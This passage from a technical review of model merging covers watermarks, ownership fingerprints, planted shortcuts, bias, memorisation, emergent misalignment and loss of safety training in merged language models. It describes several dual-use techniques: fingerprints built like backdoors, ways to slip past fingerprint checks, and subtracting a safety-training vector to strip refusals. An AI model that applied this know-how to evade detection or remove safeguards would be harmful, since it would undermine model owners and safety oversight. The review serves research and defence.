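| German | 41.4 | 26.0 | 39.8 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics | 25.0 | 5.0 | 28.5 | 42.1 |

With merge-adversarial training, the merged model had a stronger watermark than either parent on all three kinds of text. Averaging can have this effect because it keeps the watermark update, which both parents share, in full and halves the changes from each parent's later fine-tuning. Averaging also does this after ordinary distillation, but there the merged model had a weaker watermark than the better parent on every kind of text. Both fine-tuning runs used unmarked text, so they may weaken the watermark through similar changes, and averaging does not reduce the changes they have in common. It is unclear why merge-adversarial training overcomes this in merged models but not in the individual parents.

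The advantage persisted when Scharff and colleagues merged the result again with a model fine-tuned on French. It also appeared when they merged a fine-tuned model with the watermarked release, a common way to recover abilities lost in fine-tuning.

Testing every such combination takes a lot of computation, but a simple merge of the watermarked release and the unmarked original is a useful pessimistic test for linear and SLERP merges. The evidence comes from models that were half release and half fine-tuned descendant, each merged with another fine-tuned descendant. Each final model was paired with a simple merge containing the same share of the release, counting only what came directly from the release. The simple merge had the lower detection rate in 93% of cases.

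The exceptions were all in mathematics. Scharff and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the model's answers too predictable to leave much room for a watermark. The check also fails for TIES, where they detected the ordinary distilled watermark in 79.7% of English texts after the simple merge but in only 32.0% after the more complicated one, so a developer who relied on the simple merge would greatly overestimate how well the watermark survives.

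### Costs and untested cases

Most of the loss in quality comes from the watermark itself, not from training it to survive merging. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any fine-tuning or merging. The three test scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Unmarked | Ordinary distillation | Merge-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of English text (lower is better) | 3.81 | 5.39 | 5.69 |
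| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 67.5 | 67.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.0 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 61.9 | 58.5 | 59.3 |

Scharff and colleagues conclude that merge-adversarial training does not reduce performance before merging compared with ordinary distillation. Their benchmark results mostly support this, with one exception: after fine-tuning, the French version of the model scored 54.4% on MMLU with merge-adversarial training, against 60.9% with ordinary distillation. For AAR, merge-adversarial training also made the text somewhat more repetitive.

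The training took three times as much processor time as ordinary distillation, with about six hours on eight processors compared with four hours on four.

The experiments cover models of up to 8 billion parameters and three ways of merging. Scharff and colleagues did not test methods that discard more of each update and enlarge the rest, such as DARE-TIES, or methods that search automatically for the best combination of parents. Their longest chains had two or three merges, while popular public models can have longer histories. They also did not test other kinds of watermark, including Google's SynthID and those that depend on the meaning of a sentence instead of its exact tokens. GaussMark would need a different form of the training because its signal lies in the relation between the text and the secret noise. The program would have to run the detector at every step and calculate how each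 weight affects the detector's score.

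## Ownership fingerprints

A trained-in text watermark affects everything a model writes, whereas a fingerprint appears only in answers to secret prompts. The owner draws up a list of prompts and answers and fine-tunes the model on it, minimising

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

Here p_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer y to the prompt x, and the sum runs over the list. The owner then publishes the weights and keeps the list secret. If a company later sells access to a suspiciously similar model, the owner sends it the prompts and counts how many of the expected answers it gives. The owner can do this without seeing the model's weights, which a company breaking a licence is unlikely to publish.

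A fingerprint is structured like a backdoor, in that a secret prompt triggers a specific output, but the output is harmless and only identifies the model. A fingerprint set contains several triggers, sometimes thousands, so a merge can destroy some and leave others.

### Plausible but uncommon answers

An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the right answer to a fingerprint prompt made of random words, but a company can easily filter out such prompts. Ordinary English prompts get past the filter, but teaching a model random answers to them damages its general ability.

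In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) use ordinary prompts with plausible but uncommon answers as fingerprints. Their method, Perinucleus sampling, ranks the possible next tokens by the original model's probabilities. It skips the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 80%, then picks one of the next three at random. For example, one prompt about project documentation breaks off at "often overlooked until the", and the expected answer begins with "final stages".

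Because the original model already gives such answers some probability, training doesn't have to change it much. Nasery and colleagues added 24,576 fingerprints to Llama-3.1-8B with little loss on benchmarks. With random answers to English prompts, performance dropped significantly after 256 fingerprints.

They also limit the damage by replacing the weights after each training step with a weighted average of three parts original model and one part newly trained model, and by mixing text written by the original model into the training data. With 1,024 fingerprints, these two precautions raised the mean benchmark score from 58.0 to 61.1 but lowered the share of fingerprints that survived later fine-tuning from 97.1% to 77%.

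### Merging a model with 1,024 fingerprints

Nasery and colleagues merged the fingerprinted model with either the original Llama-3.1-8B or its instruction-following version. The table shows the percentage of the 1,024 prompts for which the merged model's most likely answer was still the expected one.

| Fingerprinted model's share | Original, linear | Original, SLERP | Instruct version, linear | Instruct version, SLERP |
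|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96.1 | 97.6 | 95.1 | 95.7 |
| 0.8 | 94.1 | 96.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| 0.7 | 89.8 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| 0.5 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 61.1 | 61.2 |
| 0.2 | 11.7 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Fingerprint survival drops most steeply between shares of 0.5 and 0.2, by 51 to 71 percentage points. The experiment tested no shares in between, but linear interpolation suggests that half the fingerprints would survive at a share of about 0.4.

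The table shows that survival thresholds vary widely between fingerprints. In linear merges with the original, about a quarter of the fingerprints needed a share above 0.5, 62% needed one between 0.2 and 0.5, and 12% still worked at 0.2. The choice of answers may have helped, since an answer that was already fairly likely has a smaller margin to overcome than a random word.

At a share of 0.2, SLERP preserved 3.8% of the fingerprints in merges with the original, while linear averaging preserved 11.7%. This difference is hard to explain because the two methods should give almost identical results for models this similar.

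### How many matches are enough

At a share of 0.2, the merge destroys about 90% of the fingerprints. The owner can still recognise the model if an unrelated model would rarely match the remaining ones.

Suppose the owner sends 100 of the prompts to a merged model in which one fingerprint in ten has survived. Assume that an unrelated model gives the expected answer to any one prompt with a probability of 1%, and that matches on different prompts are independent. The merged model should give about ten expected answers and an unrelated model about one. The probability that an unrelated model gives ten or more is

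P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(100 − j) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁸

where j runs from 10 to 100 and C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of 100. If the owner claims the model whenever there are at least six matches, the false positive rate is about 0.05%, and the test recognises the merged model about 94% of the time. But if unrelated models matched 10% of the prompts, ten matches would prove nothing.

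Nasery and colleagues derive a more cautious rule. Their method picks each answer at random from three candidates, so as long as the choice stays secret, no unrelated model can expect to match more than a third of them. For M prompts, k candidates per prompt and a required number of matches m, the false positive rate (FPR) satisfies

FPR ≤ exp[ −(2/M)(m − M/k)² ]

With 1,024 prompts and three candidates, the owner needs 401 matches to guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. Every merge with a share of 0.5 passes, with at least 626 matches, and every one with a share of 0.2 fails, with at most 120.

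However, a match rate of one third is a worst case. Before fingerprinting, the original model gave the expected answers an average probability of only 1.4%. If unrelated models matched each answer independently at that rate, 28 matches would be enough for the same false positive rate. All four merges at 0.2 and three of the four at 0.1 would then pass.

The independence assumption is the weak point, because models trained on similar text may favour the same uncommon phrases. Counting matches in real models that have no fingerprint is safer. Nasery and colleagues did this with 14 public models and found that as few as ten prompts separated them fairly well from six fingerprinted ones.

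Testing also uses up the owner's prompts, because a company that learns which prompts are fingerprints can block them. If one fingerprint in ten survives and the owner doesn't know which, each test takes about 100 prompts, so a list of 1,024 is enough for about ten tests.

### Eight prompts with the same answer

An older method, instructional fingerprinting, trains a model to answer eight prompts of jumbled characters with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". In *Have You Merged My Model?*, Cong, He and colleagues (2024) fingerprinted Llama-2-7B-chat this way and merged it with WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model from the same base.

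In a plain average, none of the eight prompts worked at shares up to 0.3. Three worked at 0.4, six at 0.5, and all eight from 0.6 to 0.8. With TIES, four worked at a nominal share of 0.1, and all eight from 0.3 upwards.

Cong and colleagues count a fingerprint as lost if fewer than half the prompts work, so it would count as lost in the merge at 0.4. That threshold seems too strict for such an odd answer. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing "hedgehog" in Japanese in reply to any one prompt, a test of eight prompts would produce a match by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

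They conclude that the fingerprint survives in every merged model worth stealing, meaning one that keeps at least 70% of both the chat model's safety score and WizardMath's mathematics score. At shares from 0.1 to 0.8, every merge that met this standard used TIES, so the result provides little evidence about plain averaging. Each score also comes from only 50 questions.

Cong and colleagues also report that watermarks do not survive merging. The watermark they tested makes the model write "You have activated the watermark" when its weights have full precision and answer normally when they are rounded to 8 bits, rather than putting a statistical signal in the text. In plain averages, the message never appeared when the watermarked model's share was up to 0.6, but it appeared in 43.5% of answers at 0.8 and 91.8% at 0.9. This watermark may be so easy to dilute because its weight changes have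 to be small enough to disappear in the rounding.

### MergePrint

Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (*MERGEPRINT*, 2024) tried to make a fingerprint that survives merging even though the owner can't know which other models will be merged in, or in what proportions. Their method uses a single prompt and a one-word answer such as "transformer".

The first step is to search for a prompt of 32 tokens that already inclines the owner's model towards the answer but has little effect on the base model. The second step trains the weights, but measures the loss on a heavily diluted blend instead of on the owner's model itself:

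θ_blend = θ_base + 0.1(θ_owner − θ_base)

The later merge-adversarial training for text watermarks uses the same idea with random shares. The blend contains only a tenth of the owner's update, so training has to make the update strong enough to produce the answer at that share. The search makes this easier, and the second step takes only 18 training updates, or about seven minutes.

Yamabe and colleagues compared MergePrint with instructional fingerprints on the same two models that Cong and colleagues used, putting the fingerprint first in one parent and then in the other. The table shows how often, in per cent, the merged models gave the expected answer to the instructional prompts.

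| Fingerprinted parent's share | In WizardMath, plain average | In WizardMath, TIES | In Llama-2-chat, plain average | In Llama-2-chat, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 99 |
| 0.7 | 97 | 14 | 96 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

MergePrint's answer appeared every time in 19 of these 20 combinations. The exception was the plain average with a 0.1 share of Llama-2-chat, where it appeared 86% of the time.

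The 15% for an equal average with Llama-2-chat is far below the six out of eight prompts that Cong and colleagues found with the same models. Part of the difference may be because Cong and colleagues accepted the answer anywhere in the reply, while Yamabe and colleagues required it at the start.

MergePrint's fingerprint also survived in larger merges. Yamabe and colleagues added six other models one at a time, giving every model an equal share, and the fingerprint disappeared only with TIES, when they added the last model. Short answers were much more reliable than long ones. In equal averages of two models, single-word answers appeared every time, ten-word sentences 66% of the time and random strings never.

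### Which parent carries the fingerprint

With TIES, the instructional fingerprint survived far better in Llama-2-chat than in WizardMath. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that fingerprints last longer in models whose abilities survive merging well, such as Llama-2-chat. Their scores don't support this well. When Llama-2-chat's share was 0.1, the merged model's safety score with plain averaging or TIES was between 0.42 and 0.44, about the same as WizardMath's 0.43 and well below Llama-2-chat's 0.51.

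Merges of two models based on Mistral-7B, Abel for mathematics and Shisa for Japanese, also give mixed evidence on whether a fingerprint survives along with its model's abilities. An equal TIES merge kept most of the Japanese and little of the mathematics, and Shisa's instructional fingerprint survived while Abel's did not. But an equal plain average kept Abel's mathematics and lost much of Shisa's Japanese, and Shisa's fingerprint still did better, at 65% against 0% for Abel's.

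Another possible explanation is that the survival threshold depends on the fingerprinted parent's margin for the secret answer and the other parent's margin against it, and both margins change when the fingerprint is moved to the other parent. Training may produce a large margin in one model and a small one in the other, even if both models give the secret answer every time before merging.

TIES can widen the gap because it favours larger changes over smaller ones when they conflict. If fine-tuning moved Llama-2-chat's weights further than WizardMath's, more of its changes would be kept, including those that carry the fingerprint. The same fingerprint in WizardMath would often be discarded in favour of Llama-2-chat's changes. Comparing the sizes of the two updates would test this.

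Even MergePrint failed in one case, when the fingerprint was in Abel and the models were merged with TIES. The fingerprint almost never appeared at nominal shares from 0.3 to 0.9. These merged models solved at most 20% of a set of mathematics problems, while an equal plain average solved 42%, so Yamabe and colleagues argue that nobody would have reason to steal Abel this way.

### A watermark that appears only in French

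*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) replaces the secret answers with a red-green watermark that the model uses in only one subject or language, such as French. During training, one part of the loss teaches the model to imitate watermarked predictions on French text, and another keeps its predictions on other text unchanged.

To check a suspected copy, the owner asks 1,000 ordinary questions in French, joins the replies and tests for an excess of green tokens. A merge or other change can weaken the watermark in every reply and still leave it detectable in the joined text, because the detection score grows with the square root of the text's length.

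Gloaguen and colleagues tested the method on three models with up to 8 billion parameters. They detected the watermark every time after fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and automatic rewriting of the replies, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The watermark even survived fine-tuning on French conversations.

In the same comparison, fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, made Perinucleus fingerprints undetectable in all three models, although Nasery and colleagues had found that 77% survived training on that dataset. Gloaguen and colleagues used a stricter test. They fine-tuned for longer at a higher learning rate and counted only exact copies of a whole reply, with the cautious threshold of 401 matches, whereas Nasery and colleagues checked a single token per prompt.

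The comparison does not include merging, but the results for ordinary text watermarks allow a rough estimate. The red-green watermark in Qwen-2.5-3B had an average score of about 1.0 per text when the marked model's share was 0.3. Joining 1,000 such texts would raise the score to about 32. The test ignores repeated pairs of tokens, but even if only a tenth of the tokens counted, the score would be about 10, well above the cut-off of 3.1. A watermark limited to French may weaken faster in a merge, so the estimate is only a reason to think it could survive.

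The watermark makes the French answers noticeably worse. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64% to 63%, but the average rating another language model gave the French replies dropped from 6.9 to 4.8 out of 10. A weaker watermark would reduce the damage but require more questions.

### False claims

A matching answer doesn't prove that the person who predicted it owns the model. Somebody could search another developer's model for odd prompts that happen to produce a certain word, then present them as a fingerprint. MergePrint starts with this kind of search, so its prompt might also work on unrelated models. Yamabe and colleagues found no matches in seven other models, but a prompt that worked on a third of all models could still pass that test about 6% of the time. Repeating the prompt on the same model doesn't help, because it only measures how that model responds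 again.

Nasery and colleagues propose to prevent invented fingerprints by computing each answer from the prompts and a secret key, using a function that is impractical to reverse. The owner can later reveal the key so others can recompute the answers. A fraudster would have to find a key that produces the answers somebody else's model already gives. The claimant should also have to commit to the whole list of prompts in advance, or a fraudster could try thousands of prompts and show only the successful ones.

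A thief can also add a genuine fingerprint to a stolen model. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect ownership disputes to require other evidence, such as training records, computing logs or electricity bills. Merging complicates these disputes because one model can contain several genuine fingerprints. When Yamabe and colleagues merged two models with different fingerprints and a third without one, both fingerprint answers appeared at least 93% of the time. Each answer shows that a particular model was part of the merge, but not how large its share was.

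### Removing or avoiding a fingerprint

A company can also avoid detection without changing the weights. Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to pick out suspicious prompts, and it caught the instructional ones but not the Perinucleus or French ones. MergePrint's prompts look like gibberish, so a filter would probably catch them too. These prompts are also sensitive to small changes. When Yamabe and colleagues replaced 5% of a prompt's characters, the answer appeared only 46% of the time. They present this as protection against guessing, but a service could also disable the fingerprint by slightly altering incoming text.

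Adding a standard instruction before every prompt lowered detection of Perinucleus fingerprints from 99.2% to 55.1%. Nasery and colleagues raised it back to 98.5% by including such instructions in training.

Nasery and colleagues also consider an owner who gives each customer a copy with a different set of fingerprints. Three customers could compare their copies' answers and suppress any that differ. To counter this, the owner puts each fingerprint into a random selection of copies, so that any three copies have some in common. With more than 2,048 fingerprints, each in about 24% of the copies, the researchers could almost always identify at least one of the three customers.

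The same design should help if the customers average their weights instead. Of the 2,048 fingerprints, about 29 would be in all three copies and would keep their full strength. About 275 more would be in two copies, which together make up two-thirds of the average, and the merging results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that most of those would survive too.

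## Facts, biases and harmful tendencies that only one parent learned

When customers average their copies of a fingerprinted model, the fingerprints found in every copy keep their full strength and the others weaken. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) argue that a similar rule applies to everything a language model learns in fine-tuning, so averaging preserves knowledge that all the parents share and mostly erases knowledge that only one has. They tested this on shortcuts, social bias and memorised news articles, using BERT and GPT-2, which are far smaller than current models.

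### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right label in the training data without solving the task. Zaman and colleagues planted shortcuts in BERT classifiers by inserting new, meaningless tokens into some SST-2 film reviews and labelling those reviews by a rule. One rule based the label on which of two tokens came first, and another on which came last. The tokens also appeared in a quarter of the remaining training reviews, where they had no effect on the label, so the model had to learn the real task as well. They trained each model until it followed its rule more than 95% of the time.

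Accuracy on ordinary reviews then measured how well a model did the task, and accuracy on reviews labelled by the rule measured how much it used the shortcut. A model that ignores the rule should score about 50% on the second test.

An equal average of two models with different shortcuts had neither shortcut and stayed accurate on ordinary reviews. When two models shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, their average kept the shared shortcut with a small loss. An average of six models, each with a different shortcut, scored near chance on all the shortcuts and labelled ordinary reviews significantly better than its parents did. A single model trained on all the data together lost only a few of the shortcuts.

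These results fit the rule, but some of the parents had also learned conflicting shortcuts. The two shortcuts above give opposite labels when the token for "positive" comes first and the token for "negative" comes last. Another two of the seven give opposite labels whenever both tokens are present, so any six include at least one conflicting pair. The experiment therefore doesn't show how quickly a shortcut fades when the other parents have learned no rule for or against it.

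Zaman and colleagues say the forgetting happens because different knowledge uses different weights. They estimated which weights mattered most in each model, then measured the overlap within two pairs of models, where 1 means complete overlap. The overlap was 0.81 and 0.77 for the shared task and 0.69 and 0.68 for the shortcuts. The shortcuts overlapped clearly less, but they still relied largely on the same weights.

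### Age and gender bias

To study social bias, Zaman and colleagues trained two BERT models to classify tweets, each on a different dataset. In one dataset, men had written 80% of the tweets with a positive label and 20% of those with a negative label. The other dataset had the same imbalance between young and old authors. They blended the gender-biased model with the age-biased one.

The table shows the demographic parity gap, which is the sum of the differences between two groups in how often the model assigns each label. With two labels, this sum counts the same difference twice, so a gap of 0.185 means the model assigns the positive label to one age group about 9 percentage points more often than the other.

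| Bias | Biased parent alone | Its share of the blend | Blend | One model trained on both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.185 | 0.3 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Gender | 0.122 | 0.6 | 0.047 | 0.033 |

Blending removed about two-thirds of the age bias and three-fifths of the gender bias, and lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. If each bias had shrunk in proportion to its parent's share, and the other parent had none of it, the gaps would have been 0.056 for age and 0.073 for gender. The actual age gap was close to that figure, and the gender gap was smaller.

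The two rows describe different blends, because Zaman and colleagues chose a separate share for each bias after measuring it. A user who didn't know the age and gender of the people who wrote the tweets couldn't make that choice. Training one model on both datasets reduced gender bias more than blending did and gave higher accuracy, 89.4% against about 87%. Combining the datasets makes the training data itself less biased. If they are the same size, for example, men would have written 65% of the positive tweets in the combined data instead of 80%.

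### Memorised articles

To test memorisation, Zaman and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of which were shared by all the copies. After ten passes through the data, they compared how well each model predicted the articles with how well the original GPT-2 did. A score of 1 means no difference, and a lower score means more memorisation.

The scores behave like ratios of perplexity. A trained copy scored about 1.5 on articles that only the other copies had seen, and its perplexity on new articles was also 1.5 times the original model's. The table therefore uses the perplexity ratio as the score for new articles. The last column is estimated from the other figures and compares, on a logarithmic scale, how much more familiar the articles seen by one parent are than new ones.

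| Models averaged | Articles one parent saw | Articles all parents saw | New articles | Memorisation remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 1.35 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 1.30 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.28 | 27% |

Shared articles stayed almost fully memorised, as the rule predicts. The others were only partly forgotten. The merged model retained slightly more than each parent's share, so averaging diluted these memories roughly in proportion. Its score of 0.76 is close to the original model's 1, but is better compared with its own score of 1.28 on new articles. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that merged models still remember their parents' training data better than unseen text. Merging may make a model less likely to repeat a private document, but somebody could still find out that the document was in the training data.

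Longer training strengthens memorisation. The next table, calculated in the same way, shows how many times more surprising new articles were than memorised ones.

| Passes through the data | One parent | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 17 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 33 | 3.4 |

The published memorisation score for the averaged model stays between 0.65 and 0.71 over this range. The score does not show the trend because longer training also made the models worse at predicting new articles.

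### Why merged models keep different skills

People often merge models precisely because each has a skill the others lack. If averaging simply erased unshared knowledge, this would be pointless.

Skills fade too, which is part of the answer. The equal merge of a mathematics model and a German model, described at the start, kept only half of the mathematics model's lead on mathematics. A user may be happy with half of an improvement, but a shortcut at half strength may no longer change any labels. Much of each skill also comes from the base model, which averaging leaves intact.

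Each parent's share also matters. Zaman and colleagues suggest that most individual skills are too weak to survive in a plain average of many models, which could explain why methods that keep more of each update, as task arithmetic usually does, work better.

Conflict between parents probably explains much of the remaining difference. The shortcut models all classified film reviews, so their predictions could conflict on any test input. Fine-tuning on German is unlikely to push a model away from the right answer to an equation. Merged image classifiers showed the same pattern, with a backdoor surviving far better when the other parents had learned different tasks.

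So whether knowledge is shared is a good guide to what averaging will weaken, but it doesn't tell us by how much.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of harmful material can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, models trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

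Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured how merging affects misalignment. They used versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained with LoRA to give bad medical or risky financial advice. They merged the LoRA updates of a misaligned model with those of either a harmless model or the other misaligned model. A language model then judged the models' answers to general questions.

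The table shows the percentage of broad misalignment that remained. For a harmless partner, 100% is the misaligned model's original rate, and for a misaligned partner, it is the rate expected from a straight line between the two parents' rates.

| Misaligned parent's share | Qwen, harmless partner | Qwen, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
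| 0.9 | 78 | 89 | 77 | 92 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 91 | 45 | 86 |
| 0.7 | 37 | 83 | 19 | 88 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 96 | 5 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 95 | 1 | 92 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 91 |

An equal merge with a harmless partner kept about half of the memorised text but almost none of the misalignment. When the partner was also misaligned, nearly all of the misalignment remained, even though the two models had learned from different bad advice. This may be because models trained on different kinds of bad advice share a direction in their internal activity. Nadaf measured a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 by chance.

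The shares in this experiment are hard to apply to other merges, because Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the harmless updates to match the size of the misaligned ones. Without rescaling, one model trained for document retrieval completely removed the misalignment at a share of only 0.1.

The merging method also mattered. On Qwen, with the misaligned model's share at 0.9, a plain average kept 85% of the broad misalignment and TIES kept 48%. TIES had preserved watermarks well, but in those merges one parent served as the base, so there was no second update to conflict with the watermark.

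### The narrow harm lasts longer

Merging weakened broad misalignment more than it weakened the bad advice the models had been trained to give. When the medical Qwen model had a share of 0.6 in the merge, 10% of its broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of its harmful medical answers. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two behaviours at seven shares for each of four models. The bad advice survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and the broad misalignment did in none.

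A user who merges a suspicious model and then asks the merged model only general questions could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. Anyone who knows or suspects what the bad training data was about should also test the merged model on that subject.

Zhou and Rodolà attribute the difference to redundancy. When they deleted random parts of the misaligned models' updates without merging, the trained behaviour again survived better. A difference in margins could produce the same result, since training directly strengthens the bad medical answers but only indirectly affects answers about dinner parties. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, and that stopping training early usually avoids the misalignment while keeping more than 90% of the task performance. This fits either explanation. Broad misalignment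 seems to require a larger update than the narrow task does, so it disappears first when the update shrinks.

It is unclear how robust emergent misalignment is. Only 2 of the 12 open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* developed it consistently. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. A reported rapid recovery after retraining largely vanished once they controlled for answer length. They studied repeated fine-tuning, not merging, but the curves above could depend on similar details.

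Zhou and Rodolà merged only LoRA updates. No comparable curve appears to exist for averaging all the weights of narrowly misaligned models, or for a political slant trained into one parent.

### What joint training adds

Merging separately trained models is not equivalent to training one model on all their data. Zhou and Rodolà studied models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. They tested whether these models could recover a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal, though none had been trained to recover such words. A model trained on two other tasks together succeeded 23.7% of the time. Models trained on only one of those tasks succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and merges of these single-task models succeeded between 6.2% and 12.6% of the time.

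The best weighted combination of the two separate updates reproduced only 37% of the jointly trained update, measured by squared length. Adding the missing part to the base model alone had no effect, but adding it to that combination restored the full ability.

Harmful data may work similarly. Nadaf trained on a fixed amount of bad advice spread over four subjects and found that separately trained updates and the greater variety of data could not together explain all of the resulting broad misalignment. Testing a merge of narrowly trained models may therefore underestimate the harm from mixing their training data.

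### Losing safety training in a merge

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, may also be limited to one parent. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that common merging methods pass on unsafe behaviour along with the parents' expertise. To prevent this, they choose the merging coefficients using examples of both safe answers and the desired skills. But adjusting the coefficients alone can't give the merged model a refusal that none of the parents has learned.

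This seems to conflict with Zhou and Rodolà's results, where merging with a harmless partner removed the misalignment. The base models may explain the difference. Theirs had already had safety training, so merging shrank the harmful update and left that training intact. If the base is a raw pre-trained model and only one parent has had safety training, that training is part of the parent's update, so merging shrinks it too.

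*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measures the second situation by blending the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models at shares from 0.1 to 0.9. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base models' scores of about 43% to 60%. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen.

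These tests don't support the paper's claim that such a blend is at least as safe as the public base model. A raw base model may be bad at following instructions, so a blend that follows them well but refuses less could be more useful to someone with harmful aims than either parent. The knowledge test measures only knowledge, which merging is unlikely to change, and not how readily a model complies with harmful requests.

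*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a safety-trained model with its own fine-tuned version reduces the loss of safety from fine-tuning and improves performance on the new task, without additional safety data.

A harmful parent's effect depends on the direction of its update as well as its share of the average. In 2024, *Navigating the Safety Landscape* described a "safety basin", a region of weights around a safety-trained model in which it stays safe. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat for five passes through 100 harmful examples was enough to move it out of the basin. *AsFT* (2025) finds that the basin is narrow in the direction of harmful fine-tuning and much wider along the line between the versions of the model with and without safety training. These two directions are almost perpendicular, so harmful fine-tuning does not simply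 reverse safety training.

Merged models may also fail in ways that a simple filter misses. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes replies with toxicity scores too low to trigger a refusal, even though, by other measures, the model has drifted away from its safety-trained parent. The paper's merging method limits that drift.

### Subtracting a harmful tendency

A developer can try to subtract a bad tendency instead of diluting it. Ilharco and colleagues proposed this use of task vectors, which has the same weakness as subtracting a backdoor vector. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* reports that subtracting too much often damages fluency and task performance, while subtracting too little may leave the bias in place.

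Harmful tendencies are hard to separate from useful skills if the same update carries both. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for a set of directions, in the weights or in the model's internal activity, that affects only safety, and found none. Nadaf tried three ways of editing broad misalignment out of a model's weights after training, and the misalignment remained each time. Blocking the relevant internal activity during training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. None of these results shows how a narrowly trained tendency declines as a developer subtracts more of its update.

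Subtraction can also remove safety training. The survey warns that anyone who has a model's weights from before and after safety training can compute the difference and subtract it.
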